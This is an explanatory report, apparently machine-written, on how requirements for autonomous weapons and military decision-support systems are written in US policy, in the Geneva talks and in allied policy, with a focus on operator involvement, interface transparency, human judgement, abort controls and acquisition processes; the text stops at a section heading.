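# User involvement and transparency in requirements for autonomous military systems

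## Requirements, users, transparency and human judgement defined

Armed forces buy weapons, drones and targeting software that do part of their work without a person directing each step. Before engineers build such a system, somebody writes its requirements. A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or allow, written so that a test can show whether it does. Requirements cover how quickly and in what conditions the system must work, and what the people who work with it must be able to see and change. They are part of acquisition, the whole process by which a military specifies, develops, tests, buys and updates a system. These systems include autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator, and decision-support systems, which are software that proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the decision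 to a person. The operator is the person who runs the system and can activate, supervise or stop it.

The people who specify and design an autonomous weapon decide, before it is used, what its operator will be able to see, understand and stop. An operator cannot press an abort button that no one specified, or heed a warning that the designers kept off the screen. Public argument about these weapons mostly concerns the moment of attack, when the operator has only the options that earlier choices left open.

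The United States has the fullest public record on these choices. Its main policy text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026, the president used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year, so its wording may change.

### From military need to fielding

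Under the directive, a requirement begins when the heads of the combatant commands, which run American operations, identify a need that autonomous weapons might meet and send it to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The Chairman assesses the resulting military requirements, including the "key performance parameters", the few figures that matter most to whether a system is acceptable. The armed services then design and develop the weapon. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for everything except the AI, and works with the department's chief AI officer on testable requirements for the department's AI ethics principles. The services test the weapon, and for larger programmes a separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the plans for testing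 in realistic conditions and evaluates the results. Many autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding, when units receive a system for real operations.

Much of this happens early. Outside the largest programmes, the Department of Defense counts formal development as starting only after the preliminary design review, by which point an outline of the system already exists. The services must train operators, and designers must give them an interface they can understand, but the department assigns operators no part in writing the requirements. A service can still involve them in other ways.

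ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on anti-drone weapons. In the memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department that buying, testing or delivering a system is not a success unless operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right people, permissions and training in place. He also called for legal reviews within ten days of the reviewers receiving the information they need. Both instructions are meant to get usable equipment to units, but a ten-day review leaves little time to discover that an operator cannot see something important.

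### What a testable requirement leaves out

In a hypothetical case, an army wants a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and then dives on a target. Its officers state the need as "the operator can abort an attack". No test can show whether the munition meets this need, because the statement gives no deadline, acceptable failure rate or conditions. A requirements writer therefore changes it to "an abort command takes effect within 2 seconds in 99% of trials while the link holds". Engineers then know to build a radio, a control and a manoeuvre that carries the munition away from the target, and testers know to measure the time between the command and its effect.

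Even this version needs more decisions before anyone can test it. If testers run 100 trials and accept up to one failure, a munition that obeys in time in only 97% of cases would still have about a one-in-five chance of passing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 99%, they would need 299 consecutive successes, and somebody has to decide whether the programme can afford that many trials.

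The requirement's wording has larger omissions. "While the link holds" excludes jamming, which a competent enemy will try. The two seconds start when the command goes out, so they exclude the time the operator needs to notice a problem and decide what to do. At 100 metres a second, the munition covers 200 metres between the command and its effect, and it will already have covered a good deal more while she was deciding. Most importantly, the test does not check whether she knows there is a reason to abort. If a family walks up to the target vehicle and her screen shows only a coloured box around it, she will not use the abort command, even if it works perfectly.

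The army could add a requirement that trained operators notice such a change in time to act. Testing this would involve people as well as radios, and researchers have proposed frameworks for writing such requirements. The numerical requirement is narrower than the need it replaced, so a programme can meet it in full without meeting the original need.

### Users and their part in the work

A user is anyone in the force who works with the system, including operators, commanders, maintainers and trainers. They are likely to want different things from the same abort control. The operator wants one quick movement that works with gloves on. Her commander, who has few munitions and doesn't want to waste any through an accidental abort, may prefer a second keypress to confirm. A maintainer cares about the log that shows whether the radio or the software caused a failed abort. The trainer would like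 the control to stay in the same place after every update, so that people trained on earlier versions don't have to unlearn a habit. A programme office that says it has consulted users may have consulted only commanders, who have more rank and more time for meetings, and it will then add the second keypress without having asked the operator.

User involvement means that users take part in setting, trying out or revising requirements. Training them on the finished product does not count. Some forms of involvement give users more influence than others. In consultation, an analyst might interview a dozen operators, but the requirements writer can use or ignore what they say. Trying a prototype also gives users evidence, which matters because people are poor at predicting how they will work with a machine they have never used. In a simulator, for example, designers may find that operators are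 looking at the map when the warning appears on the video feed. Users with the power to reject have more influence still, because the programme cannot proceed until someone fixes the fault or openly overrules them. Influence also depends on timing, since operators who first use the system after the contractor has settled the hardware can change little beyond details such as the colour of a warning.

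Human-systems integration, the engineering side of this work, means fitting a system to the abilities, numbers, training and safety of the people who use it. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, which they edited for NATO's transformation command, treat autonomy as a capability that a system has within an arrangement of organisations, policies, guidance and human control. On that view, the user is part of what engineers design for from the start. NATO's chief scientist, Major-General Husniaux, argues in the same volume that technology has to develop together with the views of operators, lawyers and doctrine writers.

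ISO 9241, the International Organization for Standardization's civilian series on how people interact with systems, calls for designers to start from an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments, to involve users throughout, and to revise the design after evaluating it with them. It defines the context of use as the users, their goals and tasks, their equipment and the surroundings in which they work. For a weapon, the context also includes time pressure, terrain, civilians and an enemy who is trying to make the system fail. An abort control that passed a test on a clear range with one munition in the air may fail a tired operator watching six at night, even though no component has changed. If a requirement leaves out the context, the tester has to choose one, and may choose an easier one to meet a budget and a deadline.

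### Transparent to whom?

Transparency is how far a system lets a person see what it is doing and why, what it will do next, and its level of confidence. The term is of little use unless we specify the person. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) draw on earlier research to argue that explanations of AI systems depend on who receives them and for what task. For example, in the directive, the Department of Defense asks for "transparent feedback on system status" for operators, and for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. A programme could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

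The operator needs information she can read in seconds on a small screen. It must show what the munition is tracking, with what level of confidence, and when her last chance to stop it will come. Testers and lawyers have weeks, and want records that she could not use during an attack. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 and require teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. Such a record helps an investigator trace a fault afterwards but does not help the operator at the console.

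The public needs to know what the rules are, but the United States has not published its current targeting doctrine. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and although the new text is unclassified, the latest public edition dates from 2018. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, by Bloomberg reporters who reviewed the new text, reports that its drafters foresee a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Outsiders have no good way to compare the two accounts without access to the doctrine. From here on, transparency means transparency to the operator unless the text names another audience.

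A transparent system does not guarantee that its user will understand the situation or check the system's output properly. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as the situation demands. A crowded display can reduce situation awareness, and one that makes output look certain can plausibly increase automation bias, so whether transparency helps needs to be tested experimentally.

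### Categories of weapon autonomy

The Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator selects individual targets or a specific target group | Depends on the weapon; some home in with no further input |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The system | Intervene and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable |
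| Autonomous | The system | The definition guarantees nothing |

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones. The semi-autonomous category is wider than its name suggests, because the system may find, track and prioritise targets, choose when to fire and guide itself to impact, provided that a person chose the target. It also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on only after launch, if the crew's tactics maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. The classification of these missiles therefore depends on how the crew aims and times the shot rather than on the missile itself.

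The same hardware can therefore change category depending on how it is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, which would make it autonomous. Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can step in. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described a stricter practice in which the operator makes the final decision on each target, which makes the drone semi-autonomous. Inspecting the hardware would not settle a similar dispute over how the Turkish Kargu-2 drone was used in Libya. Its manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator carries out its strikes, while some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that it had attacked without a data link to anyone.

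Part of the trouble is that the department defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what it "is intended to" do, so one weapon can fit both definitions. Lundgren and Wood object to definitions that shift with each deployment. They suggest that an insurgent who rams a gate with a self-driving car is using an autonomous car as an autonomous weapon, but that the car itself has not become one. By the same distinction, the Altius may be a weapon capable of autonomy that its users operate as a semi-autonomous one. The capability matters as much for requirements as the present use does, because an order or a software setting can switch the weapon to its more autonomous mode without changing the operator's screen.

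The boundary of a "specific target group" is also uncertain. The department's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks, but it rules out a general type of tank. Just Security gives a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the swarm arrives. The department does not say whether the swarm may then attack the tanks one by one. If it may not, somebody must write a requirement that the swarm detect the change and either request approval again or abandon the attack.

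### Judgement and control

Human judgement is a person's own assessment of whether force is lawful and right in the circumstances, made with enough information and time to affect the decision. Human control is a person's power to direct, limit or stop what a system does. The American standard, which does not require constant control, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that the Department of Defense does not define. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level changes with the environment.

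A person can have judgement without control. For example, an officer might use a hypothetical munition that cannot be recalled and that hunts radar signals, as the Israeli Harpy has done since the early 1990s. She studies the area, concludes that the only radar transmitting there belongs to an enemy air-defence battery with no civilians near it, limits the search to one hour, and launches. She has exercised judgement, but she has no control after launch. If an ambulance stops beside the radar twenty minutes later, her assessment is out of date and she cannot act on a new one. She would need a recall link and some way of seeing the ambulance. The operator with the two-second abort command and the coloured box has the opposite problem. That operator can already intervene, but needs a better picture and more time to look at it.

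## What government policy and the Geneva talks require of the design

Government policy is the first thing that determines whether a designer may build a radar-hunting munition that its operator cannot recall, or a weapon whose operator sees a coloured box but not what she is about to hit. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Allied governments have their own policies, and diplomats in Geneva have spent 12 years discussing international rules.

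### The American directive in 2012 and 2023

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design must allow "appropriate levels" of it | Same phrase, which reviewers now apply to the planned way of using the weapon |
| Interface | Readily understandable to trained operators | Same, with an example: show which actions fall to the operator and which to the system |
| Feedback on system status | "Traceable" | "Transparent" |
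| Switching functions on and off | Clear procedures | Same |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Lost or degraded link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not pick new targets | No equivalent sentence |
| Testing | Realistic conditions, adaptive adversaries | Same, with adversaries who take practicable countermeasures |
| Emergency waiver of senior review | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

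The rewriting left the central requirement almost unchanged. Designers must still leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, though whether anyone exercises that judgement depends on training and orders. Because the requirement covers commanders as well as operators, a commander's careful assessment before launch can meet it even if nobody can intervene afterwards. The radar-hunting munition could comply in this way. In 2023 the Department of Defense added that reviewers must consider judgement in "the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". A programme therefore has to describe who will plan an attack and how, which brings part of the context of use into the review.

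The clauses on the interface come closest to a requirement for transparency. They now require "transparent" rather than "traceable" feedback, which seems to help the operator because it suggests information visible at the time, not a record that mostly helps an investigator trace an event to its cause. However, the department does not define "transparent", and the feedback concerns only "system status", which an engineer could reasonably take to mean the operating mode, link strength and remaining fuel. A screen that showed only these, and not why the munition selected a particular vehicle or with what confidence, would arguably comply. A strict reviewer could ask for more, because the department says these clauses are meant to help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets.

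The clause on deactivation is also weaker than it looks. Designers must provide clear procedures for switching "system functions" on and off, but the clause doesn't explicitly cover stopping an attack, so a switch that works only before launch could satisfy it. For weapons that contain AI, the department set a stricter standard in 2023, when it added its AI ethics principles to the directive. The "governable" principle requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. An AI-guided munition without a recall link fits this principle poorly, although its makers might argue that a self-destruct timer is enough.

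Other changes in wording matter more to an engineer. In 2012 a weapon that could not finish its attack within the intended time had to stop or "seek" more input from a human operator before continuing. Since 2023 it has had to stop or "obtain" that input. Read literally, the newer text means that sending a request over a jammed link is no longer enough, and the weapon must end the attack if it gets no answer. The weapon must now also stay within the intended area. Its designers will need a way to estimate its position when the enemy jams satellite navigation, and a rule for what it does when the estimate becomes too poor to trust.

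The Department of Defense's 2023 policy dropped an explicit rule for designers that was in the 2012 version. The rule required them to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, after losing its communications link, could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. Testers could check this by cutting the link and observing the weapon. Under the 2023 version, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to act autonomously. Officials may therefore still catch a drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails.

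The 2023 text also drops "human" in several places, so "human-supervised" weapons become "operator-supervised" ones. This changes little, because the text defines an operator as a person.

The department wrote in 2012 that tests and training "ensure" that weapons work as expected, but in 2023 it changed this to "provide sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more honest, because it takes many trials to demonstrate even a 99% success rate for one abort command. The department sets no figure for sufficient confidence, and says its research officials still have to establish minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It does count "faulty human-machine interaction" as a possible cause of failure, so blaming a bad attack entirely on an operator who misread the screen is inconsistent with the department's definition of failure.

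### Senior review and the weapons that escape it

Before formal development begins, three officials must approve any autonomous weapon that needs senior review. In the 2023 version, they are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The number of things the officials must verify grew from five to seven for the first review and from six to seven for the second. The additions include requirements that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that someone monitor the fielded weapon for changes in its environment, data and use.

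The second review, before fielding, matters more for the operator because the programme must then produce evidence about people using the system. In the first review, before development, officials check that the design has the "necessary capabilities" for human judgement, which a programme can argue from drawings. Before fielding, the Department of Defense requires that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgement. The department does not specify what counts as a demonstration, so a week of trials with tired crews and an afternoon with the contractor's own staff might both qualify.

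Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from the review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. In 2023 the department extended the defensive exemption to weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The defensive exemptions have never covered weapons that select people as targets. The department does not ban those weapons, but requires the senior officials to review them.

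Software that is not part of a weapon seems to fall outside the directive, because the department excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". The directive covers a weapon that suggests targets to its own operator, but probably not a separate decision-support system that ranks targets for a headquarters, which then assigns them to aircraft. The officers in that headquarters may need a clear interface as much as any drone operator does, but the directive's clauses on interfaces would not apply to their software.

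A variant of an approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. Nobody has said how much retraining of a target-recognition model counts as a substantial difference, and a team that updates its software every month has an obvious incentive to judge each change too small to need a new review.

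The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in an urgent case. The interface must still meet the department's standard, but the three officials no longer have to verify that it does. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exclusion, although the armed services have a separate duty to obtain legal reviews.

Users have no guaranteed role in this process. The working group that advises the senior officials has members representing the offices for policy, acquisition, research, law, AI and testing, and four parts of the Joint Staff. Some members may have operated weapons in the past, but the department reserves no seat for a current operator, trainer or maintainer.

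### Why "appropriate" has no definition

In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the American delegation expanded on its earlier defence of the word "appropriate" as deliberately vague. It argued that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

The American position is stronger because some weapons leave much less time for a decision than others. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears 20 kilometres away reaches a ship in about 67 seconds. If eight arrive together, the crew has roughly eight seconds for each one. If a person must approve every shot, the crew may not fire in time to save the ship. A munition that searches for vehicles in a town usually leaves more time for a decision, and far more civilians are nearby. A single rule for both weapons would be too strict for the ship's defences or too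 lax for the munition.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has criticised the American formula as too weak and has pressed for "meaningful human control". The difference matters for weapons like the radar-hunting munition, whose user exercises judgement but has no control. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the September session in Geneva, Bonnie Docherty asked delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The American drafters mostly avoid the word "control". In 2023 they replaced their 2012 wording about "loss of control" to unauthorised parties with wording about those parties "interfering with the operation of the system". Both phrases concern hackers, so the change did not reduce the operator's power. The department still uses the term "operator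 control" in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

The American argument against a single level of judgement for all weapons is a good one, but it does not rule out a minimum for each kind of use. The department could, for example, publish one minimum for defending ships against missiles and a higher one for attacks in towns. It already does something similar by exempting certain defensive weapons from senior review. Without published minimums, a programme short of time can describe whatever level of judgement its existing design allows as "appropriate", and the senior reviewers, if they see the weapon at all, have no agreed standard on which to base an objection.

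### American changes in 2026

The president's June memorandum set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive. It was part of his push to make the military and the national security agencies adopt AI faster, which Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The deadline fell around the beginning of September, but the department had reportedly published no revision by the end of that month.

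When a revision appears, the demonstration before fielding, the interface clauses and the list of exemptions will influence what an operator gets more than the phrase about human judgement will. Readers will probably look for that phrase first, but its survival would not prove much, since officials can keep an undefined phrase while changing everything that gives it effect.

The April targeting doctrine, whose drafters expect AI to initiate actions while a human monitors, raises the same problem. The word "appropriate" does not rule out that arrangement or specify what the monitor must be able to see. Someone monitoring an AI that proposes a strike every 30 seconds needs a very different screen from an officer who plans two strikes a day.

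### Britain, NATO and Australia

America's allies also leave the level of human involvement to context. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts that this may mean real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance, so British policy could also allow the radar-hunting munition.

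One of the ministry's principles goes further than requiring feedback on status. It requires the relevant people to understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and designers to make the means of understanding an explicit part of the system. Adding a manual or a training course afterwards would not be enough. In JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, the ministry turned its principles into instructions for the teams that develop and use these systems. Those teams still have a good deal of room to interpret "relevant" and "appropriate".

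NATO governments agreed six principles for military AI in 2021. The explainability and traceability principle is that AI applications should be suitably understandable and transparent. The governability principle includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles give countries that buy equipment together a useful common vocabulary, but they are too general to serve as requirements for a particular weapon.

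At the Geneva talks in 2019, Australia described its approach as a "system of control", which spreads human control over many stages, including legal review, design, training, rules of engagement and the planning of each attack. This is realistic about how armed forces work, but it makes responsibility harder to locate, since people at each stage can assume that those at another have dealt with a problem. An operator with a poor display may be the last control in such a system and have little power to fix earlier problems.

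### What the Geneva experts agreed

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its members told a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The instrument could therefore become a binding treaty or something much weaker. The group, chaired by Dutch Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

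The Geneva group's working definition covers more weapons than the American one. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, the chairman, in den Bosch, told delegates that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered and rejected wording about a system's purpose. A drone that can choose its own targets would therefore seem to count even if its present users approve every target. The US Department of Defense goes by intended use when it classes a weapon as semi-autonomous. The two definitions are closer on target groups, since the chairman also accepted a particular formation that the attackers have picked out, but not a general class of targets.

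The draft of July 2026 was more specific about human judgement and control than anything in the American directive. Human Rights Watch listed four components of its paragraph 36. Each of them can guide a designer:

- A responsible chain of command must oversee the weapon, so that a person can assess whether its use is lawful and ethical. Commanders would need information as well as operators.
- Users must be able to limit the scale of use, the type of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon needs software that stores these limits and obeys them.
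- Only a human may change the targets or the mission. A weapon must not give itself a new task when it runs out of targets.
- People must be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, which calls for a link or some other means of stopping it.

This list partly answers the American objection to fixed standards. Commanders of ships and ground units can choose very different limits on time and area, but both need a weapon that accepts limits. Testers can also check most of the list, for example by setting a limit of three engagements, presenting four targets and seeing whether the weapon stops after the third. It would be much harder to test whether a person in the chain of command can judge whether an attack is lawful.

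Much of this seems to have stayed in the final report. When in den Bosch presented the report a week later, in a session included in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said it included a requirement for control and human judgement and specified how people should exercise them. A few hours before adoption, Türkiye's delegate still referred to a clause about mission parameters.

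The order of the words had changed, though, from "context appropriate human judgment and control" in the March draft, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, to "control and human judgment", the phrase both Türkiye and the chairman were using by September. The new order separates "human" from "control", which Docherty had asked delegates to avoid. A government could use it to argue that the control need not be human, for instance when software enforces a boundary that nobody is watching. Türkiye put on record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant, direct human control.

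### What the delegates deleted

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wanted to keep the July draft as a minimum. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) singled out a paragraph requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The draft also called for testing in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC considered these requirements essential to meaningful human control.

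The argument for predictability is strongest for weapons that nobody can recall. An officer who launches a radar-hunting munition must rely entirely on predicting what it will do over the next hour. If its behaviour is unpredictable, her judgement about the attack is a guess, however carefully she studied the area. An operator who can watch and intervene depends less on prediction but still needs to know when to pay attention.

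Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants in a January meeting objected that the draft omitted predictability, traceability and reliability. The July draft included all three. According to press reports, delegates removed the requirements for predictability and reliability in September, along with one for people to check targets. Austria's delegate later confirmed that "important paragraphs" had been removed and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but he did not list them. The group's rules allowed this because no part of the text had consensus until all of it did, as the experts noted at the top of the previous December's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

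In den Bosch told the same session that the report's measures for reducing risk depend on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. This requirement is vaguer than reliability but may demand more of a designer. Engineers can measure reliability on a range without operators, but to test understanding they have to ask people to predict the weapon's behaviour and compare the predictions with what happens. Operators will benefit only if governments specify who must understand the weapon, since the requirement could otherwise be met by the contractor's engineers alone.

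The July draft had already dropped another rule that designers could have applied directly, which restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC wanted the restriction back because other objects can change status quickly. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon reaches it. The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks. Under both rules, a manufacturer would know which kinds of target to leave out of a weapon's recognition software. The American department has no equivalent rule and would consider such a weapon case by case.

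### The November decision

The experts' report went to the convention's review conference in November 2026, when support for a treaty was already broad. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, counted more than 70 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the draft in March. The UN General Assembly had asked members of the convention to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and in October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

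The convention works by consensus, however, so a large majority cannot adopt new binding rules on its own. Russia and the United States were among the states that opposed such rules. The Russian delegate had told the September meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control, a position close to the American defence of the word "appropriate".

The conference gave the experts two more years, with a mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) is closer to the ICRC's view because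 the diplomats had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

A weapon that enters development in 2027 will therefore probably have its main requirements settled before any new international rule could apply to it. Its designers may still find the experts' list useful, especially if they hope to sell to several governments. In the meantime, their obligations come from national policy and the existing laws of war.

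### From policy to practice

These texts are good evidence of what governments say they intend, because officials and diplomats fought over individual words and critics can quote any sentence a government accepts in public. They provide little evidence of what a particular operator can see on her screen. Outsiders can read the seven questions for the Department of Defense's senior reviewers but have no general right to the answers. The department does not require its officials to publish the results of these reviews, the waivers they grant or the decisions that exempt a weapon.

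International checks are no easier. Türkiye accepted the experts' report on the understanding that it does not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Anews reported that procedural disputes at the November conference prevented member states from reviewing how they were carrying out the existing convention.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which studies arms and conflict, briefed the Geneva delegates on procurement in March. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the briefing among the session's events. During procurement, officials specify how people and machines will interact, and the policy phrase "readily understandable" may become a requirement that a contractor has to prove it has met.

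## How military buyers write requirements and where users come in

Until 2025, an American officer who wanted a loitering munition with a readable screen had to take the idea through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the procedure the armed forces used to decide what to buy. According to Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025), the process relied on paperwork and checklists. The services wrote long justifications for new programmes and took them through layers of approval at the Joint Staff, with other people representing the operator for most of the process.

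### Who spoke for the operator under JCIDS

| Step | Result | Who spoke for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Study a gap in what the force can do | Initial Capabilities Document, which describes the gap | The service's requirements staff, or a combatant command that had reported the problem |
| Compare possible solutions | Analysis of alternatives | Analysts, who could interview operators |
| Set performance figures | Capability Development Document, with minimum and desired values | The service's requirements staff |
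| Review the figures jointly | Approval by the Joint Requirements Oversight Council | The services' vice chiefs, with comments from combatant commands |
| Write the contract | Detailed specification | The programme manager and human-systems specialists |
| Test in realistic conditions | Report on whether the system works | Serving operators, using a nearly finished system |

Many of the requirements staff had operational experience, but it could be out of date. A pilot who left the cockpit eight years ago knows what combat is like but may never have supervised six drones at once. Serving operators were guaranteed a role only in operational testing, because American law defines it as a test of whether weapons suit "typical military users". By then the contractor had built the hardware, and changes were expensive.

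The service that sponsored a weapon proposed its key performance parameters. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 5123.01H* (2018), the charter for the process, a Joint Staff official called the gatekeeper then designated some of them as joint requirements. These were needs that several services shared, such as a common data link. An abort control on one service's munition would probably not have qualified, so the service could have relaxed the two-second deadline without asking anyone else.

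The department's 2022 instruction on human-systems integration, DoDI 5000.95, makes the programme manager responsible for the work. The specialists have most influence while the performance figures are still in draft. Suppose a sponsor wants a munition that one soldier can carry and use, and so fixes the crew at one and the control tablet's weight at a kilogram. The specialists later find in a simulator that an operator cannot follow both the map and the video on a screen that small. They can rearrange the screen, but adding a second operator or using a heavier tablet would mean reopening a document that a dozen offices have already approved.

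### The 2025 replacement

In August 2025, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS. The order returned requirements to the individual services after 22 years of joint control, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* noted. JCIDS's successor, the Joint Force Requirements Process, took effect on 15 January 2026, according to the Military Health System's slides, *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*.

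*Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a November memo from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes how the reformed joint requirements process would work. Each year, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council ranks the main operational problems facing the whole force. A new engineering office takes these problems to companies and runs experiments with possible solutions. A new board, led by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommends money from a reserve fund for the most promising solutions.

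Each service writes and approves its own requirements. The Joint Staff reviews a service's document only if the Vice Chairman signs a memo giving a legal basis for the review. The Joint Staff then has 15 days and one round of comments.

The November memo mentions industry more than a dozen times but never mentions operators or human-systems integration. Its experiments must involve "stakeholders", who might include operators, and combatant commands can still submit their needs. The memo also calls for the services to remove reviews and certifications that add little value. A human-factors review is an easy target because its main benefit is preventing accidents, which is hard to see. Acquisition staff will also have more freedom to trade performance for speed or cost, so a manager who is behind schedule might accept a four-second abort if nobody has protected the two-second figure.

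The change could still help operators, because a service that wants a better screen no longer has to persuade all the others. JCIDS never guaranteed operators a place in the process either. Much depends on the rules each service writes for itself, some of which are unfinished. The U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026), for example, applies only until the service completes its permanent policy.

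Directive 3000.09 still makes the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs responsible for assessing military requirements for autonomous weapons, but the reform removes the Joint Staff from most work of that kind. The overdue update to the directive will have to specify who does it.

### The software pathway and the user agreement

Software programmes that follow the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) were already exempt from JCIDS five years before the department abolished it. The pathway covers both stand-alone applications, such as a program that ranks targets for a headquarters, and software embedded in weapons.

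A programme begins with a capability needs statement, a short, prioritised description of what users lack. The "operational community" drafts it and a sponsor approves it. The sponsor is an official with the authority to argue for the capability and for the people and money to support it. For the munition's tablet, the statement might be that operators must notice a changed target in time to abort. It would leave out the size and colour of the warning, which the team works out later with users and keeps in a backlog, a ranked list of tasks.

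Before a programme can move from planning to development, the sponsor and the programme manager must also make a user agreement. It commits operators' time, so that they can explain the conditions they work in, try early versions, support tests and shape detailed requirements. Without that commitment, a squadron commander has little reason to lend her best operators to a programme office. The agreement also settles who decides which features come first and when a version is ready for operations. The other four documents required at this stage are the needs statement, the acquisition strategy, the test strategy and a cost estimate.

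The team then builds a basic version for users to criticise. A stand-alone application must be in operational use within a year of the programme first committing money to it, and new releases must follow at least annually. Software inside a weapon goes to a realistic test environment every year until a unit accepts the weapon, and to the weapon itself after that.

At least once a year, the sponsor and the users judge whether the improvements came in time and were worth the money. Officials use this value assessment to adjust plans and budgets.

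Operators have a much firmer position here than they had under JCIDS, but they are not parties to the user agreement, which the sponsor makes on their behalf. The department defines user acceptance as operational users verifying that the software can meet their stated needs in representative conditions, but who has the power to reject the software depends on each agreement. The department also says it will not use the data it collects from these programmes for oversight, so a weak agreement may go unnoticed. Auditors have found programmes that struggled to involve users effectively.

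A different weakness of the value assessment is that it can miss a decline in how carefully operators make decisions, because it measures whether the software improved the mission. An operator who now approves targets twice as fast, while giving each one half as much thought, could honestly report an improvement.

### What the September 2026 instruction adds

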